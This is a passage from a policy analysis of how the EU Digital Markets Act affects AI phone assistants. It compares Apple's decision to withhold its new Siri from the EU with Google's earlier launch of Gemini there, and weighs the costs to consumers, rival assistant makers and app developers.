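The best evidence of Apple's motives would be whether Siri AI itself had to go through the Trusted System Agent. A company worried mainly about hijacked assistants would apply the same restriction to its own. Apple's 18-month plan suggests that Siri AI could work without the intermediary, at least at first. There may be good technical reasons for that, but it would also have given Apple a head start.

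### Withholding compared with launching first

In Daring Fireball, John Gruber describes the two companies' strategies as asking for permission and asking for forgiveness. He thinks that launching first is a poor strategy in the EU, and that Apple learned this when regulators found existing iPhone features in breach of the DMA. He argues for withdrawal partly because helping competitors connect their products is expensive for Apple, even though the law makes it free for them.

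| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on EU phones | The old Siri | Gemini |
| New access for rival assistants | None until Siri AI launches | Most of it due by August 2027 |
| Engineering for rivals | Can wait until Apple wants to launch | Required now, under a binding order |
| Main commercial cost | Lost sales and a less attractive phone | Loss of Gemini's exclusive access |

Gruber is right about the direct costs. While Apple withholds Siri AI from the EU, it doesn't have to document and support new functions for competitors. It also avoids the risk of launching a product that breaks the DMA, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

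Withholding the new Siri also costs Apple sales. Apple isn't selling its HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, in the EU. Some people may also choose an Android phone for its better assistant, and iPhone owners may get used to ChatGPT instead of Siri. Nobody has published figures on how many customers Apple has lost, so it isn't possible to say which strategy costs less overall.

Google has so far benefited from launching first. MacRumors points out that Android users in Europe have Gemini while Google works on compliance, though it isn't clear whether they have its newest feature, control of other apps. Google will have had about 18 months between the start of the Android proceedings and the main deadline, which is roughly the time Apple asked for and didn't get.

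The two cases differ legally because the Commission never released Google from its duties and could still investigate it for breaking them, while Apple wanted a promise in advance that it could wait. For a small company with a rival assistant, the effect is much the same, because the phone maker's own assistant has better access for a year and a half. The Commission's objection that a delay would entrench Apple therefore also applies to Google. If the Commission wants companies to discuss compliance before they launch, it shouldn't leave them worse off for doing so.

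### Who has lost and who has gained

EU users cannot use the new assistant, the Siri mode in the iPhone's camera, the new writing tools or the app that keeps past conversations, all of which are available elsewhere. Joswiak called this the most serious harm to consumers that the DMA had caused. His claim is hard to judge while the assistant is still in beta. EU users have also avoided any security flaws it has, but there is no evidence that these have hurt anyone.

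Rival AI companies haven't gained any new access, because Apple doesn't have to give them the same access as Siri AI until Siri AI launches in the EU. But for now, they don't have to compete on iPhones there with an assistant that can do things theirs can't. Whether this has brought them more users in the EU is unknown.

App developers in the EU, whom the DMA is supposed to help, have a more definite complaint. Apple doesn't let them test or use the new Siri features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. A company in Berlin with mostly American customers has to prepare its app for Siri AI without trying it on an iPhone, while its American competitors can test on one. The Berlin company can test on a Mac, but that is a poor substitute for an iPhone if people use the app while walking around.

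Markeviciute (2026) asks what measurable benefits consumers and company founders get from the law in return for such delays. The Commission's best figure comes from Mozilla, which reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA required Apple to offer users a choice of browser. This shows that people switch when a phone makes it easy. But Firefox was already finished and only had to be offered to users, while a rival assistant needs access that Apple hasn't yet built. Until Apple builds it, EU iPhone owners have neither the new Siri nor a rival that can do the same things.
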